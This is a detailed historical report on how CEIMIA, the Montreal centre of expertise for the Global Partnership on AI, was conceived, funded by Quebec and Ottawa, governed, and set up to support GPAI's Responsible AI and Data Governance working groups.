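# The founding and mandate of CEIMIA, the Montreal centre of expertise for the Global Partnership on AI

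## What kind of international AI body did Canada and France want?

CEIMIA, the Centre d'expertise international de Montréal en intelligence artificielle, is a Montreal non-profit that gives administrative and research support to international groups of experts on artificial intelligence (AI). It dates from 2020, when it became one of two centres of expertise for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which 14 countries and the European Union launched that June. Canada and France had by then been planning GPAI for two years. For more than the first year, their published plans did not include a centre in Montreal.

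### From study group to panel

The idea goes back at least to March 2018, when, according to Nicolas Miailhe (2018) in *AI & Global Governance*, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed an international panel while presenting France's national AI strategy. Canada and France first put a joint plan in writing on 7 June 2018, just before a Canadian-chaired summit of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, Canada's innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, and France's research minister, Frédérique Vidal, called for an "international study group" that would bring together government experts and people from science, industry and civil society. The group would analyse scientific, technical and socioeconomic information about AI and identify the consequences of its use, and the ministers wanted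 it to be able "to work independently". "A small permanent structure" would support it, but they gave no location, size or budget for this structure. They left the group's scope and governance to a task force, which was due to report by the end of the year.

The next step was a one-day G7 conference in Montreal on 6 December 2018, with about 150 participants, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* (McIntyre, 2018) reported that the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, presented the project there under a new name, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI). Mounir Mahjoubi, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, made the announcement with him.

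The study group had now become a body with members. Under the proposed mandate that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would set up working groups and write reports and assessments when its members requested them. It would also look for gaps in the AI work of other bodies, such as the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an organisation of advanced economies. The two governments had asked in June for analysis of AI and its consequences, but by December they wanted the analysis "to guide AI policy development and the responsible adoption of AI", and they had dropped the word "independently". Their eight sample themes included privacy, the future of work, human rights and "Acceptance and Adoption of AI".

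### The comparison with the climate panel

In Paris on 12 November, Macron (2018) promised in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* to use France's 2019 G7 presidency to create an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC is a United Nations body whose scientists assess published research on climate change, and its reports gave governments a common factual basis for negotiating the Paris Agreement. Macron wanted the OECD to support the AI body's work on innovation, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, to support its work on ethics.

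Some of the resemblance is real. Both plans bring experts from many countries into working groups that write assessments, and both aim to give governments a shared point of reference. GPAI also took some phrases almost word for word from the IPCC's statement of its role. In its list of frequently asked questions, GPAI (2021) described its work as assessing information on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis" and referred to "options for adaptation and mitigation".

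IPAI did not adopt the IPCC's method. IPCC authors review existing scientific literature under detailed rules, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The IPAI mandate contains no procedure for choosing authors, reviewing drafts or expressing degrees of certainty. Miailhe, who supported the IPCC model because it could supply "a solid base of facts and benchmarks", had warned that critics faulted the IPCC for imprecision in how it attributes certainty and that an AI panel would have the same problem. The panel would also have to decide how to treat reports published outside peer-reviewed journals, which make up much of the writing on AI. The IPCC is open to all UN member states, while IPAI began as a project within the G7.

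In *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"*, Eline Chivot argued in December 2018 that the model was wrong in principle. She said that assessing the literature works for climate change because there is an objective truth to find, but that it cannot settle ethical questions about AI or determine how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for technological progress. She wanted the G7 to focus on joint research between AI laboratories instead. Her objection is strong for several of the sample themes, such as "Equity, Responsibility and Public Good", but weaker for a theme like the future of work, where a panel could at least establish what has happened to jobs.

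By October 2019, Malik Ghallab, a French robotics researcher active in the planning, had told CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that the climate panel had inspired the project but that the new body would probably work differently.

### From one secretariat to a secretariat and two centres

The most detailed version of the original design dates from 16 May 2019. Bains and Cédric O, who had succeeded Mahjoubi, presented it in Paris after a meeting of G7 digital ministers. It had two parts, both drafts for discussion. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* lists ten shared values, among them transparency, democratic institutions and closing digital divides. It acknowledges that the values could conflict and proposes a review of the arrangement within three years of its launch.

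The second part was an organisational fact sheet, the Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An annual high-level meeting would give strategic direction, a steering committee would oversee the panel, and a yearly plenary of experts would carry out its work plan. A single "independent Secretariat" would handle administration, act as the contact point for participants and manage relations with other international organisations. The plan included no centres of expertise. The French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* is the same sheet, except that it omits the word "independent". This may only be a drafting difference, since the secretariat's duties are identical in both versions.

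The two governments expected to launch the panel formally that August at the G7 summit in Biarritz. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union as having expressed interest, but does not list the United States.

At Biarritz, the leaders acknowledged a proposal from Canada and France, by then called the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), but did not launch it, according to the French launch release of June 2020, reproduced in the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. They also welcomed the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI (OECD, 2020). At a conference in Paris in late October 2019, Macron announced that GPAI would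 have a secretariat at the OECD and two centres of expertise, in Montreal and Paris. Inria, the French national institute for computer science, would run the Paris centre.

Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) described the new blueprint more fully in November. The OECD would organise agendas and work plans, and the centres would support four expert working groups. French and Canadian officials were still doing most of the negotiating. Japan, which had expressed interest in May, was staying out for the moment. Its vice minister for innovation policy, Koichi Akaishi, said the idea was "not so clear for us".

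The record does not show who proposed the new design. The closest evidence is the OECD's statement that an unnamed "group of OECD countries" had asked it to host the secretariat. The official reason for the arrangement is that it would link GPAI's technical work to the OECD's policy work, which explains the secretariat but hardly explains the two centres. Canada had a domestic reason to want one of the centres in Montreal, because Quebec had been campaigning for an international AI organisation there.

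### The American refusal and reversal

By January 2020, every G7 country except the United States backed GPAI. In WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, gave two reasons for staying out. She feared that GPAI would be "too heavy-handed" and said it was unethical to hold AI back so far that people would not want to use it. She also thought it would duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the US had endorsed.

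Cédric O said he had some sympathy for the worry about American companies, but argued that without common rules, a Chinese model of AI, in which the technology is used to control the population, could spread to western countries. This argument is slightly awkward for a body whose advice would not be binding, as WIRED pointed out. France and Canada responded to the concern about duplication by saying that the OECD would partly support GPAI and that they had designed it to complement the OECD's programmes.

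Given that second reply, the OECD secretariat may have been a concession to Washington. But Macron had asked for OECD support in November 2018, before the panel had a name, and Parker was still objecting two months after Macron announced where the secretariat would be.

The US changed its position in late May 2020, and Michael Kratsios, its chief technology officer, gave China as the main reason. In Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020), he conceded that the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but said this one mattered as a check on China's approach to AI. In the Associated Press's *US Joins International AI Panel*, he said Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) suggested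 that the US also wanted closer ties with other democracies to protect its lead in the technology.

Kratsios's other reason was that the project had changed. He said in Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics* that the earlier plan had been "overly focused on regulation" and had paid too little attention to research and commercialisation. He told the Associated Press that American negotiators had worked hard to establish that GPAI would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body".

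The published texts partly support his account. Canada and France had never proposed to give the panel power over standards, so on that point the US obtained a clarification at most. Other changes fit his account better. The UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) drops the reference to guiding AI policy development and puts "cutting-edge research and applied activities" at the centre of the work. It also refers to the OECD's Recommendation on AI for the members' shared values, whereas the 2019 draft had its own list of ten. Innovation and commercialisation is one of the four themes, but it was already on the negotiators' list in November 2019. Without the negotiating drafts, it is impossible to tell which of these changes Washington asked for.

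Kratsios also told Fox News that China would not be able to join. But under the membership rules that GPAI later published, any country may apply if it endorses the values in the OECD Recommendation or an equivalent set of principles. The existing members then decide by a two-thirds majority.

### The launch and the governing bodies

In a declaration of 28 May 2020, the science and technology ministers of the G7 (2020) said they intended to launch GPAI, though press reports of that day described it as already launched. The formal launch followed on 15 June. The 15 founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation as the working groups' themes, and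 asked the experts to look first at how AI could help with the COVID-19 pandemic. The OECD was still finalising the terms on which it would host the secretariat.

Much of the 2019 structure survived. The table sets the draft fact sheet beside the arrangement that GPAI described in 2021.

| Body | Draft of May 2019 | GPAI in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top level | Annual high-level meeting, which gives strategic direction | Council of ministers or deputy ministers, which gives strategic direction and has the final say, including on membership |
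| Steering committee | Members from states, industry, science and civil society; two or three meetings a year | Five government and six non-government members, who develop work plans and establish working groups |
| Experts' plenary | Carries out the work plan and meets once a year to produce a report | 100 to 150 experts, who prepare annual reports and recommendations from the working groups' projects |
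| Secretariat | One secretariat for the whole panel | An office at the OECD in Paris, which serves the council and the steering committee |
| Centres of expertise | None | Montreal and Paris, which serve the plenary and its working groups |

The council is a stronger body than the high-level meeting in the draft, which had no stated power to make decisions. Governments are a minority on the steering committee, but they have the final say through the council. The US initially held out but soon took a leading role. At GPAI's first summit, in December 2020, Macron welcomed the US, Italy and Japan to the steering committee, alongside Canada and France (*Remarks by President Emmanuel Macron*, 2020).

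The important change for Montreal is in the last two rows. In 2019, one office was to support both governments and experts. In GPAI, the OECD secretariat supports the decision-making bodies, and the two centres support the experts, each covering two of the four themes. According to IndiaAI, the steering committee can guide both the centres and the secretariat. The founding members asked the centres to provide administrative and research support for the working groups' practical projects and to plan the annual plenary, starting with the one Canada was to host in December 2020.

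## Why was one of the centres placed in Montreal, and who paid for it?

Quebec approved funding for an international AI organisation before Canada and France had a joint plan for one. On 21 March 2018, eleven weeks before the Canada–France Statement, the provincial cabinet authorised its minister of international relations to grant up to C$5 million to Montréal International, the investment promotion agency of Greater Montreal. The money was for a "World Organisation of Artificial Intelligence" with its seat in Montreal. The decree, published in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2018), the province's official journal, does not mention a centre of expertise.

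### A grant for a world organisation

The decree describes this organisation's role in one sentence, as a forum where members could reach a consensus on the norms and practices that should govern the new sector. That role is closer to standard-setting than anything Canada and France later proposed. The cabinet named no prospective members or partner governments, and it left the conditions of the grant to an agreement between the minister and the agency. It said Quebec wanted to host the organisation to confirm Montreal's place as an international hub for AI.

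The minister and the agency finalised their agreement on 28 March, three days before the end of Quebec's financial year. The agency welcomed the money the same day. In Montréal International's *New measures to expand international talent pool* (2018), its president, Hubert Bolduc, said the new body would reinforce the city's "status as a global AI hub" and join 65 other international organisations there.

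Attracting international organisations was Montréal International's original mandate when it opened in 1996, according to its *2021 Activity Report* (2022). By 2021 it counted 67 of them in the city and said it had brought in half. Montréal International's *Ville d'organisations internationales* (2019) lists the agency's funders as the private sector, the federal and provincial governments, the metropolitan community and the city.

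Both governments also used Montréal International to support other organisations. A second Quebec decree of 21 March (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2018) granted the agency up to C$4 million to create a non-profit that would build a French-speaking network for the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and trans people. Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions' *Grants and Contributions* (2018) lists a federal agreement, begun that June, that provides C$24.2 million to help the agency expand and maintain the headquarters of the World Anti-Doping Agency. The AI grant followed an established practice, and Quebec did not need an invitation from Canada or France to make it.

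### From the grant to the joint announcement

Nadine Girault was Quebec's minister of international relations when the two governments announced the centre. She later gave the provincial cabinet a short account of the campaign in *Engagement du Québec à respecter la Recommandation du Conseil de l'OCDE* (Girault, 2021). She wrote that her ministry had been in contact with Ottawa since September 2018 about creating an international organisation for AI ethics in Montreal, but she did not describe any meetings or say what Ottawa replied. The Canadian and French draft of May 2019, eight months later, still included no centres.

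On 6 September 2019, soon after the Biarritz summit, Girault and Bains, the federal minister, announced an international centre of expertise in Montreal to support GPAI. In the joint release, Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création* (2019), the federal government committed to pay up to C$10 million over five years once the centre was operating. Girault said the agreement came from intensive work between the two governments in the preceding weeks. The two governments called Montréal International a key partner in the discussions.

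The release does not mention a centre in Paris or a secretariat at the OECD, both of which Macron announced only in late October. The Montreal centre was therefore the first part of GPAI's new structure to become public. Since Quebec had been asking for an AI organisation in the city for well over a year, its campaign is the most likely reason GPAI has a centre there. But this does not prove that Quebec or Canada came up with the idea of two centres, because France could have agreed to the design privately before September.

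Quebec described the centre as the outcome of a "structured" effort to give Montreal an international body specialising in AI. The 2018 decree had aimed for the seat of a world organisation, but Montreal got one of two support centres for a partnership with its secretariat in Paris. The decree covered only the "creation" of an organisation, but by September 2019 the two governments were describing the C$5 million grant as money to create or attract one.

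### The reasons that officials gave

Girault called Montreal "ideally suited" to host the centre, according to the English version of her statement in BetaKit's *Canadian, Quebec governments pledge $15 million to create AI centre in Montréal*. She cited the city's scientific network, universities, innovative companies and the work of its leading researchers. According to the joint release, Montreal had 9,000 students in university programmes in AI and data processing, and 91,000 skilled workers in information and communications technology. Its AI sector had also received more than C$500 million in foreign direct investment since 2017 and nearly C$1 billion in public funds.

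Some of these figures are imprecise. The 91,000 workers are in information technology generally, and *Le Québec et la France, partenaires stratégiques en intelligence artificielle*, a June 2020 release from the Cabinet de la ministre des Relations internationales et de la Francophonie, gave the same number for the whole of Quebec. The release also gives figures for AI itself: more than 300 researchers and doctoral students, 15,000 experts and 11,000 students in related fields. It describes this as one of the world's largest concentrations of researchers in deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI.

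The public investment is a weaker argument for a centre that would work on responsible AI. The largest item the governments named in September 2019 was C$230 million for Scale AI, a federally backed industry group that promotes the use of AI in supply chains. Only C$40 million came from the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the federal programme for AI research. *Intelligence artificielle profil sectoriel 2022* (2022), Montréal International's brochure on the local AI industry, later listed the C$15 million for CEIMIA as a public investment, alongside C$329 million for the adoption of AI in Quebec.

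The ethics argument fits GPAI's work better. The two governments said Montreal was at the forefront of international discussions on ethical and responsible AI, and Girault's 2021 paper for the cabinet mentions the Montreal Declaration, a local statement of principles for responsible AI development. Yoshua Bengio, the founder and scientific director of Mila, the city's AI research institute, became co-chair of GPAI's working group on Responsible AI when the partnership launched, as the institute announced in *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*.

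Bolduc's point about the city's other international organisations does not appear among the reasons in the joint release. It was mainly an argument for Montréal International's line of work and had little to do with AI.

### Influence as a motive

In her November 2021 paper, Girault attributed the centre to "influence diplomacy". She described AI as a race in which Quebec was well placed to join the leading group, and wrote that her ministry's diplomatic work had made it possible to attract one of GPAI's components to Montreal. She did not credit the city's researchers or companies.

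The two accounts are compatible, since a government can lobby for a city that is also well qualified. Girault stated the motive publicly in September 2019, saying the agreement would help position Quebec's expertise internationally and increase the province's influence. When the centre opened in June 2020, Montréal International also published a statement predicting that it would "do much to promote our city's expertise around the world".

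Girault had an interest in crediting diplomacy because her own ministry had conducted it. She wrote her paper to persuade the cabinet to endorse the OECD's AI principles, and used the centre as an example of what Quebec had already gained. Still, the order of events supports her account. Quebec had offered money for an organisation in Montreal and raised the matter with Ottawa before any published plan for GPAI included a centre.

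The decrees, releases and cabinet papers contain no call for bids, shortlist or comparison of cities, or any other evidence that Canada considered a city besides Montreal. The September 2019 release mentions Toronto, Waterloo, Edmonton and Vancouver only as other places with clusters of AI companies and laboratories. Most of the stated reasons explain why Montreal was suitable, but not why it was a better choice than Toronto, which also has leading researchers and a large technology industry. In these documents, Quebec's support set Montreal apart, including C$5 million that the province had reserved for an organisation in the city. Unpublished files may contain a federal comparison, but Quebec's request was about Montreal from the start, so the federal government may never have compared cities.

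### Quebec's place in the Canadian delegation

Quebec also wanted a part in GPAI itself, and got one through Canada's membership. On 6 September 2019, Bains and Girault said they were working on a memorandum of understanding that would give Quebec a particular role in Canada's representation.

The Quebec cabinet approved the text five days later, in a decree published in the Gazette officielle du Québec (2019). Under Quebec law, such an agreement is valid only if the cabinet approves it and the minister responsible for Canadian relations signs it. Signing took until the following spring. A later decree gives three dates for the memorandum, 4 December 2019, 17 December 2019 and 9 April 2020, probably because different ministers signed on different days. Girault's paper gives only April 2020. The two governments made the memorandum public on 15 June 2020, the day GPAI launched.

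Its model was an agreement that lets Quebec take part in Canada's work at UNESCO. In the preamble, published by the Gouvernement du Québec, the two governments recognise that Quebec's distinct character, based partly on the French language and a unique culture, gives it a particular role internationally. This reasoning fits education and culture better than AI. For GPAI, the ministers relied instead on the strength of Quebec's AI sector, especially in responsible AI.

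As part of the Canadian representation, Quebec can take part in GPAI's activities, put forward scientific perspectives and recommend experts for the working groups, according to the June 2020 release, *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, 2020). A separate administrative arrangement covers costs and the number of Quebec representatives in each body. The Quebec cabinet exempted this arrangement from the usual approval and signature on the ground that it would have only minor effects on relations between Canadian governments.

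Girault described these rights more generously in 2021. She wrote that Quebec could participate in all of GPAI's bodies and "name" experts to the working groups. She attributed the selection of two Quebecers as co-chairs, Bengio for Responsible AI and Jean-François Gagné for innovation and commercialisation, to this power. The word "recommend" is more reliable because both governments used it in their joint release, while Girault was writing for her own cabinet. She also called Quebec's position "observer status" and said that no other federated state had a similar status in GPAI.

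She told the cabinet that the memorandum allowed her to speak at the opening of GPAI's summit on 11 November 2021, where she planned to announce Quebec's commitment to the OECD principles.

### The founding budget

The initial budget was up to C$15 million over five years, with C$5 million from Quebec and up to C$10 million from the federal government. By November 2021, the United Kingdom had added C$1 million, though Girault did not explain what it was for. She expected further contributions from GPAI's members.

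It is unclear whether the full federal contribution of C$10 million was for the centre. In September 2019, the two governments assigned it to the centre's activities. In the June 2020 release, they said the same amount would support both CEIMIA and GPAI, but did not say how they would divide it. Girault's paper again lists all C$10 million as funding for the centre.

Ottawa's public register of grants shows a smaller amount. Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions' *Grants and Contributions* (2020) records a non-repayable contribution of C$8,818,000 to Montréal International, which was leading the creation of the centre. The money, for 9 July 2020 to 31 March 2025, was to help pay the operating costs of establishing "a new international non-governmental organization" in AI in Montreal. The entry does not name CEIMIA, but the description and dates fit no other organisation in these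 documents. The remaining C$1,182,000 of the federal promise may have gone to GPAI's other costs, which would explain the wording of June 2020, but the entry does not confirm this. Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions' *Grants and Contributions* (2025) extends the agreement to 30 September 2025 without adding money.

Quebec's share also went to Montréal International. When CEIMIA opened in June 2020, the decree authorising the C$5 million still reserved it for the World Organisation of Artificial Intelligence. The cabinet did not correct this until 24 March 2021, when a new decree redirected the grant to the creation of CEIMIA and required a new agreement with the agency (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2021). By then, Quebec had been counting the money towards the centre's budget for a year and a half. The new decree does not show whether Montréal International had already spent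 any of it on the centre.

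## What was CEIMIA set up to do?

On 15 June 2020, Girault announced that CEIMIA was in operation, according to the French text of the joint release from Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada. She did not name a director or a board. Montréal International's *Official launch of the International Centre of Expertise in Montréal* (2020), issued on 9 July, named Jacques Rajotte, a lawyer and senior executive with more than 15 years in international development, as interim executive director and gave 13 July as the date of the board's first meeting.

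By then GPAI had introduced the co-chairs of both working groups that CEIMIA was to support. Their first public notices, in August and September, listed a Gmail address in Rajotte's name for questions.

### A new body with a Canadian board

CEIMIA was a non-profit, but the announcements of June and July 2020 do not state its legal form. Montréal International called it a "brand new international organization", though it was not created by a treaty between states, as international organizations often are.

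The July announcement lists five directors besides Rajotte. Patrice Bachand handled partnerships and international agreements at Quebec's ministry of international relations. Samuel Marleau-Ouellet directed the AI hub at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department that Bains headed. France Brosseau was Montréal International's vice-president for international organisations. Lyse Langlois ran OBVIA, an observatory on the effects of AI and digital technology on society. Marc-Étienne Ouimette led public policy and government relations at Element AI, a Montreal company.

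Each of the two funding governments therefore had an official on the board. Brosseau's employer also relied on both for funding. These three directors held half the seats, counting Rajotte's. The announcement gives no voting rules, so it is unclear how much control this gave them, but CEIMIA began with little formal independence from the governments that funded it. Canada also chaired GPAI's council in 2020–21. None of the five worked for an organisation outside Canada, though OBVIA may have had international members.

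The board later became more independent. The RAI Institute, a responsible AI organisation whose executive director joined CEIMIA's first elected board, said the board had three international members, three Canadian members, two government appointees and a seat for an international organisation. None of the nine people it listed worked for the Canadian or Quebec government. Langlois and Ouimette stayed on, and Ouimette, who had moved to Amazon, became chair.

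France used an existing national institute, Inria, to run the Paris centre. Inria already had staff and administration, while Rajotte had to build a team during the pandemic. A study from that autumn, published by GPAI, credits a "CEIMIA Secretariat" of four people, including him. Using Inria avoided the work of setting up a new institution, but it gave the Paris centre no more independence from government than CEIMIA had, since Inria is a public body.

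### What a centre could decide

The OECD's launch article, *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, lists Responsible AI and Data Governance as Montreal's themes, and the Future of Work and Innovation and Commercialisation as those of Paris. The split suited Quebec, which had based part of its case for the centre on responsible AI. Montreal also had duties beyond its two themes. It organised the first plenary, and GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) directed questions about the whole expert group to it.

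GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) explain in detail how the centres supported the experts. They date from a November 2022 revision, so they describe the later arrangement better than the first few months. The executive council in the table is the working-level version of GPAI's council, with a representative from every member.

| Matter | Who decides | What a centre does |
|---|---|---|
| Themes | Ministers, on a proposal from the executive council that takes the experts' suggestions into account | Has no formal role |
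| Experts | The executive council appoints them, on the steering committee's recommendation | Runs elections for the experts' chair and the non-government seats on the steering committee |
| Projects | Working groups propose them, the steering committee puts them into a work plan and the executive council approves it | Helps the groups carry them out |
| Reports | The experts leading each project approve them, and the working group's experts are solely responsible for them | Supports the experts' work and meetings |
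| Project money | Members and other contributors provide it | Accepts the money, hires contractors and reports on the budget |

A centre could not choose a theme, approve a project or decide what a report would conclude. The executive council assigned its working groups. A centre had to notify the executive council and the steering committee before starting any collaboration that involved funding or other significant support, and a single member's objection was enough to stop the plan.

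The centres did have money and staff. GPAI's members were expected to share the cost of the OECD secretariat equally, but that budget did not cover the centres, which GPAI (2024) later described as "nationally funded" entities. GPAI paid the experts no fee, so a group had to find outside help for a study that needed weeks of full-time work. A centre that could pay a contractor had some practical influence over what the experts finished.

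The Data Governance group seems at first to have expected CEIMIA to provide projects as well as support. In August 2020 the group's co-chair, Tennison, wrote in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on data governance* that the group could help shape projects that CEIMIA carried out or funded. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) repeats the passage that November, but attributes the projects to GPAI's members and "wider partnerships" instead. Neither text explains the change, which may reflect a smaller role for the centre or only a wish to attract other funders.

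### The Responsible AI group

The Responsible AI group had the broader remit of the two. It was meant to contribute to the responsible development, use and governance of "human-centered" AI, in line with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Bengio chaired it with Raja Chatila, a specialist in human-machine interaction at Sorbonne University. According to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), 16 of the group's 30 members came from the social sciences, the humanities and related fields, and 14 from technical ones. Nearly two-thirds worked at universities. The founding governments designated most members and UNESCO recommended others, but the members were supposed to act with "full independence".

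At their second meeting, on 25 August, the members decided to start with a survey of existing efforts to promote responsible AI, to avoid duplicating them. They invited bids in September and received nine. A nine-member steering committee chose The Future Society, a policy organisation, which submitted its report to CEIMIA eight weeks later, on 23 November. The report profiled 30 promising initiatives and made nine recommendations. It also found that many initiatives had struggled to get input from a representative range of people.

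The group then planned five committees, on drug discovery and open science, climate change, education, social media, and governance. The social media committee, for example, might decide what manipulation in advertising is unacceptable, and then support research on tools to detect fake news. The five committees were a wide agenda for 30 part-time volunteers, and the consultants had warned that the breadth of the subject made it hard to set priorities.

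The Future Society also won the contract for a second CEIMIA-supported study, on AI and the pandemic. Nicolas Miailhe, who had argued for the climate-panel model in 2018, worked on that study while he was a member of the Data Governance group. He did not belong to either group that hired his organisation, but GPAI's circle of experts and contractors was small. The 2022 terms require experts to withdraw from decisions in which they have a personal interest.

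### The Data Governance group

This group used the term "data governance" to cover how people collect, use, share, archive and delete the data that AI systems depend on. Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute in Britain and Maja Bogataj Jančič of Slovenia's Intellectual Property Institute co-chaired the group. Tennison said the British government had asked her to take the post. The group's 27 members included lawyers, computer scientists and people working with indigenous communities.

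The Data Governance group's remit overlapped with that of the Responsible AI group, and the members tried to divide the work. Responsible AI would look at how developers choose datasets and build systems that work without undue bias. Data Governance would look at the earlier stage, when someone collects and manages the data, and at the interests of the people the data describe. In practice, bias concerns both groups, because a biased system often begins with unrepresentative data.

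The group's written mandate names CEIMIA for only one task, coordinating with the OECD "to consolidate outputs". The members gave themselves two projects for 2020. The first was a framework for GPAI's work on data governance, which they wrote under the direction of Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna. They published a draft on an OECD blog on 3 November and gave the public two weeks to comment. The framework divides the field into technical approaches, such as privacy-enhancing technologies, legal approaches, such as data protection law, and organisational approaches, such as data trusts. The disclaimer in the final paper from GPAI (2020) attributes the paper to the Responsible AI group, presumably because someone reused a template.

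### How one report was made

The second project, the Digital Curation Centre's *The Role of Data in AI* (2020), shows how the division of labour worked. The experts agreed on the study at their first meeting, on 24 July. In August they published terms of reference and a call for bids, due by 6 September. A panel of group members assessed the bids in two rounds and chose a consortium of the Digital Curation Centre, the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics and the consultancy Trilateral Research.

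The consultants began on 17 September. They reviewed the literature, met weekly with experts and held three workshops, on languages with few digital resources, data in justice systems and open data sources. Seven of the group's members, including both co-chairs, served as a steering committee, and the whole group discussed drafts in October and November. The consultants submitted the report on 26 November. The Digital Curation Centre said it presented the findings in full at GPAI's December summit, and it published the report on 7 December.

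Much of the report is about missing data. For example, speech technology is available mostly in European languages because most other languages have too little recorded material. The report cites an estimate from 2000 that producing this material can cost US$80,000 per language. It recommends that GPAI draw up standards for managing AI data, help fill gaps in priority fields, study barriers to sharing data across borders, investigate harms from data practices and strengthen data capabilities in the Global South. The working group planned to turn these recommendations into project proposals in the first half of 2021.

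CEIMIA's part in this is harder to trace. Tennison wrote that she and Bogataj Jančič had been working with Rajotte and his team to shape the group's work, and the call for bids gave his address for questions. But the co-chairs' foreword does not mention CEIMIA, and neither the foreword nor the group's report says who paid the consultants. CEIMIA most likely paid them, since paying contractors later became one of a centre's formal duties.

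The experts controlled the subject, the choice of authors and the supervision. The consultants wrote the text, and the co-chairs said they had acted independently of the group. The report carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the views of GPAI, the OECD or their members. Thordis Sveinsdottir, the report's contact person, called the ten weeks' work a "short consultancy project" (Sveinsdottir (2021), in *Consultancy*). GPAI got a useful survey quickly, but not a formal assessment like the climate panel's.

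### The pandemic subgroup

GPAI's founding members asked for early work on COVID-19, and its task force passed the request to the Responsible AI group. In July 2020 that group formed a subgroup led by Alice Oh, a computer scientist at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Paul Suetens, an emeritus professor at KU Leuven in Belgium. Most of the subgroup's 21 members had technical backgrounds and used AI on medical problems. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's Pandemic Response* reports that the subgroup launched its own tender, received five bids and chose The Future Society.

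The consultants catalogued AI tools built to fight the pandemic and looked for what had held them back. Some developers had too little data, or scans mainly from the United States and Europe. Others had a working tool that nobody would adopt. According to GPAI's *AI & Pandemic Response Sub-Working Group Report* (2020), a Mexican institute could not convince local hospitals that its tool for diagnosing COVID-19 from medical images would reduce doctors' workload.

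The subgroup then surveyed its members on the recommendations. The 13 who replied prioritized a global framework for governing health data, public education about applications such as contact tracing, and direct support for projects that could bring quick relief. Their priorities did not include a central web portal for pandemic research, one of the consultants' four main proposals. Yet the Data Governance group's report recommends helping the subgroup build that portal. The two groups' plans differed even though CEIMIA supported both and they shared a member as a liaison.

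They also started from different positions on privacy. The pandemic subgroup thought the existing emphasis on privacy meant "missed opportunities" to save lives, and wanted to work with the Data Governance group on a better balance.

### A Montreal summit held online

The experts' first plenary, called the Montreal Summit, took place online on 3 and 4 December 2020. GPAI's page on the event describes CEIMIA as hosting it from Canada while participants came together "virtually", and Macron (2020), in *Remarks by President of France Emmanuel Macron*, thanked Trudeau for organising a "virtual" summit. CFJC Today's *Trudeau stresses digital tech's potential — and dangers — at global AI summit* (2020) also calls the summit virtual, although the article has a Montreal dateline.

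More than 200 experts took part in the plenary, along with 14 ministerial-level participants from nine countries, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. Joanna Shields of BenevolentAI, who also belonged to the pandemic subgroup, chaired it. The working groups presented their first results and discussed what to do next. The plenary was the only event that the founding documents had specifically assigned to CEIMIA, and it concluded less than five months after CEIMIA's board was due to meet for the first time.

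### Commercialisation as a domestic task

Both founding announcements gave CEIMIA work inside Canada in addition to its work for GPAI. According to the English text of the June release, which Mila published, the centre was to work with the federal government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, Forum IA Québec and OBVIA "to strengthen innovation and the commercialization of AI technologies". Montréal International wrote in July that CEIMIA would analyse ways to strengthen national capacity to commercialise and adopt AI.

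This looks odd given the division of themes, because commercialisation was one of Paris's. The Paris-supported group studied how companies and research organisations could turn research into products and get people to use them, according to GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020). Jean-François Gagné, who co-chaired the group, was the founder and chief executive of Element AI, the Montreal company that employed Ouimette. Element AI therefore had a leading role in the Paris group's work and a seat on CEIMIA's board.

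The two assignments did not formally conflict. The Paris centre supported international experts on commercialisation, while CEIMIA was to look at Canada's own capacity. As a separate organisation, CEIMIA could also accept work from its funders that had nothing to do with GPAI, and GPAI's own mission included the responsible adoption of AI. But CEIMIA was expected to help Canada's AI industry grow while also serving experts from many countries, whose reports were supposed to be independent of any government. Federal and Quebec officials sat on its first board, which made the expectation to help Canadian industry harder to ignore.

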